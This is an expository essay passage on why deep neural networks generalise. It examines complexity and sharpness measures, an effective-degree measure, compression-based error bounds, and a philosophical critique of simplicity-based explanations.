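Most of the experiments with random weights, Boolean functions and images test whether networks prefer simple functions, not whether they generalise because of that preference. Mingard and colleagues came closest to testing the second claim when they weakened the simplicity bias in tanh networks and found that they generalised worse, but the networks were small and all of one type. If simplicity is the general explanation, some measure of it should predict which of two ordinary networks will generalise better, and there should be a reason why it does.

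### Forty measures and ten thousand networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues looked for such a measure by training more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They varied the batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser, and stopped training each network at a fixed loss so that all of them fitted their data about equally well. They then calculated about 40 complexity measures for each network and compared them with its generalisation gap.

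To score a measure, they took pairs of networks and checked whether the one with the higher complexity also had the larger generalisation gap. The score is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a measure that is right for 75% of pairs scores 0.5. However, a measure can score well by tracking something else. They calculated that a measure that reflected only a network's depth and was otherwise random would score 0.362. They also compared networks that differed in a single setting and averaged the results over all seven settings. The depth measure then scores only 0.11.

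Measures of sharpness did best overall. Some of these were derived from PAC-Bayes bounds, which here depend on how much random noise can be added to the weights before the fit gets worse. Many measures based on the size of the weights did worse than chance, because larger weights tended to go with smaller gaps. This counts against the 2014 guess by Neyshabur, a co-author of both papers, that small weights are the relevant kind of simplicity.

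Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging. A measure that predicts the effect of nine kinds of change perfectly and always gets the tenth wrong is right 90% of the time on average, but it has a serious flaw as a theory of generalisation. They therefore judged each measure by the kind of change it handled worst. They compared 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of experiments, again with CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On this test, no measure did better than a coin toss, and each got the direction wrong every time for at least one change.

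This test is severe because a measure that is nearly always right but fails in one kind of situation does worse than a coin toss, which is wrong only half the time in any situation. The detailed results are more informative. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data, and norm-based measures were the best at predicting the effect of the learning rate. No measure reliably predicted the effects of width and depth, though some PAC-Bayes measures did so in a large share of cases. *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021), a smaller test, found a similar pattern. PAC-Bayes flatness measures did best overall, but many measures failed completely for at least one pair of network groups.

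A measure can predict generalisation well without causing it. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with a support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin. Its error has a provable bound that grows with the norm of its weights, and this bound may be quite accurate. But doubling all the weights after training doubles their norm without changing any classification. The norm is useful only because the training rule makes it reflect the width of the margin.

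### Flat solutions that only memorise

Sharpness has the same weakness. A common measure adds up the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight, which gives the average rise in loss after a tiny random change to the weights. Suppose a rectified linear unit has one incoming weight a and one outgoing weight b, and the only training example has input 1 and target 1. The squared error is (ab − 1)², and for any a and b that fit the example, the sharpness is 2(a² + b²). This is 4 when both weights are 1 and about 200 when they are 10 and 0.1, although the unit computes the same function in both cases.

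Dinh and colleagues used rescaling of this kind in 2017 to construct very sharp networks that generalise well, so a network does not have to be flat to generalise. The flattest networks might still always generalise, and Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, tested this with one-hidden-layer networks on a problem small enough for proofs. The inputs are strings of +1s and −1s, and the label is the product of the first two entries (their parity).

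If the hidden units have no adjustable thresholds, every flattest solution generalises, given enough examples. The number of examples needed grows only slightly faster than the length of the string, whereas for the neural tangent kernel it grows with the square of the length.

With thresholds, the result changes. Each string is a corner of a high-dimensional cube, and a straight cut can separate any corner from all the others. A network can therefore have one hidden unit for each training example that responds to that example alone. For every other string, no unit responds and the output is 0, which is neither of the two labels. With 100 training examples of length 30, this network is right on 100 strings out of about a billion. Wen and colleagues proved that it is still as flat as any solution can be. Another network, with four active units, is equally flat and gets every string right, so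 flatness can't explain why training would find one and not the other.

They then trained networks with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that looks for flat solutions, and compared the results with their theorems.

| Hidden layer | All the flattest solutions generalise | Training for flatness finds one that does |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | Yes | Yes |
| Thresholds | No | No |
| Thresholds and simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
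| Thresholds and simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

The proof for batch normalisation requires an unusually complete training set, but the experiment did not. With layer normalisation, training found a good solution even though equally flat bad ones existed, so something other than flatness must have led it there. The networks were tiny and the task was artificial, but the results refute the general claim that flatness guarantees generalisation.

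In an experiment on a more realistic task, a large reduction in sharpness also brought little improvement in generalisation. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (Glowacki, 2026) trained a transformer to distinguish two kinds of particle jet, with and without a penalty for violating a symmetry of relativity. The penalty reduced sharpness to 12% of its value without the penalty, but test accuracy was essentially unchanged (94.0% with the penalty, 94.2% without). On kinds of jet that were not in the training data, the penalty improved performance by less than two percentage points.

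### Complexity between two pictures

Measuring the function instead of the weights avoids the problem of rescaling. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) do this by gradually blending one training picture into another and recording how the network's outputs change. They fit a polynomial to the outputs, written as a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, which are standard curves that have more ripples at higher degrees. The "effective degree" is the sum of each coefficient's size times its curve's degree, averaged over many pairs of pictures. An output that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 scores 0.5. Adding a degree-10 curve with a coefficient of 0.1 raises the score to 1.5.

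In an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of settings, effective degree correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap than two versions of sharpness did, and weight norm correlated negatively. In a large image model fine-tuned on ImageNet, sharpness's correlation also had the wrong sign, while effective degree's still had the right one.

Effective degree also fits grokking better than some other measures. On division modulo 97, it rose while the network memorised the answers, peaked at about the time the network began to generalise, and then fell, whereas the weight norm rose throughout. By effective degree, the division rule is therefore simpler than the memorised answers, although the rule's output changes whenever one of the two numbers does.

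These correlations are less secure than they look. The researchers tried several versions of each measure and reported the best. The 27 combinations varied only batch size, learning rate and weight decay, not width or depth, where Dziugaite and colleagues had found every measure unreliable.

The stronger evidence comes from experiments that deliberately change the effective degree. Zhang, Li and colleagues added it as a penalty to the loss when training a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10.

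| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard | 87.80% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 87.85% |
| Mixup (training on blended pictures with blended labels) | 88.83% |
| Effective-degree penalty | 90.82% |
| The same penalty, measured between pictures of random pixels | 87.31% |

On ImageNet, the penalty raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points with one training recipe and by 0.6 with a stronger one. The gains on three language tasks were smaller than the variation between training runs. The lighter version of the penalty roughly doubles the computation needed for each training step.

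In the last row of the table, making the function simpler between random images did not help, so the benefit seems to come from simplicity near real images. That agrees with Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' finding that more accurate networks can have lower frequencies near the data but higher ones overall. Part of the gain may also come from using true labels at the two ends of each path, as mixup does, but accuracy was still 90.00% without them.

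With or without the penalty, the network trained on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues relied on the digit, and its accuracy fell to about 48% when the researchers randomised the digits. Because the digit is a simple shortcut, a stronger preference for simple functions does not discourage the network from using it.

### What a compressed network guarantees

Unlike these measures, description length comes with a proof that it limits the error of a large network. Wilson's 2025 paper, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, connects it with flatness. If a solution tolerates changes to its weights, one can record them less precisely and so in fewer bits. Wilson accepts that flatness depends on how one scales the weights, but argues, partly because of this link to description length, that its association with generalisation is not a coincidence.

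The CIFAR-10 guarantee that he cites, an error of at most 16.6%, comes from Lotfi and colleagues (2022). The Occam bound gives a sense of what this requires. For a network that fits all 50,000 training pictures, it gives 16.6% if the network has a description of about 12,000 bits, or 1.5 kilobytes. A million weights stored in the ordinary way take up 4 megabytes. (Lotfi and colleagues used a more refined bound, so their network did not need to be exactly this small.)

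Such bounds are informative but loose. Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated one from the marginal likelihood, a closely related quantity. Their bound on the error was 13.4% for a network on MNIST whose measured error was 2.3%. On CIFAR-10, Das and colleagues' well-tuned network misclassified 5.8% of new images. A bound of 16.6% helps explain why a network does far better than guessing, which has an error of 90%, but it doesn't explain why one network has an error of 6% and another 14%.

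Language models need a different version of the theorem. The basic version requires a loss with an upper limit, but their usual loss grows without limit as the probability given to the true next token approaches zero. One remedy is to mix the model's predictions with a small share of random guessing. If 1% of the probability is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens, the loss can never be more than about 22 bits per token. The basic theorem also assumes independent examples, whereas the tokens in a text depend on one another. According to Wilson, researchers have solved both problems and obtained informative bounds for models with billions of parameters. He adds that recent bounds get tighter as models grow, although counting parameters would suggest the opposite.

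### Wilson's case for the old theory

Wilson argues more broadly that no aspect of generalisation in deep learning requires a new theory. Practitioners classically restricted the class of functions to prevent overfitting. He instead recommends a very flexible class with a "soft" inductive bias, which favours some solutions without ruling any out.

His main example is a polynomial with a heavier penalty on higher powers. Suppose the curve a + bx + cx² has to pass through the point (1, 1), and the penalty is a² + 10b² + 100c². Of the many curves that do, the one with the lowest penalty is about 0.90 + 0.09x + 0.01x², which is nearly constant. With three points, only one such curve fits, so the model uses it even if it bends sharply. With many more powers, the model can fit pure noise, but it still produces a smooth curve when one fits the data. This reproduces the puzzle of the random-label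 experiment in a model that is linear in its weights.

Wilson explains the success of very large models the same way he explains double descent, by arguing that larger networks often prefer compressible functions more strongly. He also concludes, partly from the guess-and-check experiments, that generalisation does not require the biases of SGD. Peleg and Hein's results suggest a weaker conclusion, since SGD found better solutions than guess and check.

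Wilson's polynomial can both fit noise exactly and predict well, so this combination is not unique to neural networks. But Wilson chose the polynomial's penalty, while nobody designed the bias of a neural network, so the example cannot show that networks generalise for the same reason. Wilson does not claim that deep learning is fully understood, and he thinks it is distinctive in other ways, such as how networks learn their own representations of the data.

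### The objection of August 2026

In August 2026, Sterkenburg and colleagues circulated a preliminary version of a philosophical critique of this kind of explanation. In their reading, Belkin, Wilson, Mingard and others point out that a learner must have some bias to choose among the functions that fit, describe that bias as a preference for simplicity, and then assume that such a preference is good for prediction. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that there is a bias, but they think the last step lacks an argument and the word "simplicity" conceals this.

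Classical theory also favours simplicity, but by this it means a simple class of functions. If the class is small enough, training error is close to true error, so training error will be high if the class contains no good function. A network that can fit anything reaches zero training error whether or not its bias suits the problem, so training error can't reveal an unsuitable bias. The new explanation therefore works only if the bias suits the problem.

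The simplicity of a single function also depends on the language used to describe it. If a programming language had a one-letter command that printed a particular random-looking table of 128 outputs, that table would be among the simplest functions in that language. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same point about weight norm, which depends on how the model is parametrised. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of individual functions to good prediction as firmly as the classical theorems do for classes of functions.

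Compression bounds, an apparent counterexample, are tight only if functions that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen code. Lotfi and colleagues justify this condition by the large amount of structure in real datasets, which is the kind of assumption about the world that Sterkenburg and colleagues say needs support. Sterkenburg and colleagues do agree, in a footnote, that the bounds apply to individual models and can be informative.

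A defender of the bounds has a good reply. As Wilson stresses, the theorem holds for any prior, so a badly chosen one makes the bound loose but never false. Nor does anyone have to assume that a particular network is compressible, because one can simply compress it. The choice of language matters less with more data, too. If translating from one language to another takes a program of 1,000 bits, the Occam bound for 50,000 examples rises by at most 1.4 percentage points. (For the 64 examples in the seven-bit experiments, it would rise far above 100%.)

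However, the theorem gives simplicity itself no special role. Fewer than 2^12,001 functions have descriptions of up to 12,000 bits. With 50,000 examples, the classical guarantee for a class of that size is 16.6%, nearly the same as the theorem's bound for a single compressed network. Any other list of that many functions would give the same guarantee if someone fixed the list in advance and one of its functions fitted the data.

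An arbitrary list of functions would practically never contain one that fits the labels. A random function matches 50,000 labels in ten classes with a probability of 10^−50,000, and the list has only about 10^3,613 entries, so the chance that any of them fits is about one in 10^46,000. Yet a list of short descriptions does contain a function that fits real labels, or comes close. The theorem explains why such a function will predict well once training has found it, but not why training finds it or why the function exists, which depends on the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues are right on this narrower point, though it goes too far to say that only the name "simplicity" connects short descriptions with good prediction.

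### Is the world simple, or only the data?

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways of supplying the missing argument and endorse none of them. The boldest is to assume that the world itself is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, for example, proposes as a basic principle of reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues think this assumes too much about the world as a whole. Anyone who cites the success of machine learning as evidence for the assumption cannot also use the assumption to explain that success.

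A more modest possibility is that people make the data simple. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures that people sorted into ten familiar classes, and collecting and labelling data this way may leave patterns that are easy to find. This explanation works less well for language models, which train on huge amounts of text that nobody arranged for the purpose.

The third option is to give up the general principle and ask which bias suits which kind of data. Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue that photographs have statistical regularities, including correlations among many pixels, that deep networks are well suited to exploit. Teney and colleagues (2025) report that the bias of networks with rectified linear units is close to ideal for classifying images but not for tabular data.

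This option is the easiest to test, and some evidence already exists. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of CIFAR-10 and of most of their tabular datasets. But they used neural networks to encode the labels, so their result shows that networks suit these datasets, not that the datasets are simple in a language chosen independently of networks. The result is also compatible with Teney and colleagues' finding, since labels that compress well with one kind of network may compress better with another. Sterkenburg and colleagues regard the third option as a retreat, because it replaces a general rule with a separate investigation for each kind of data. They also doubt that Batterman and Woodward would call the structure they find in photographs simplicity.
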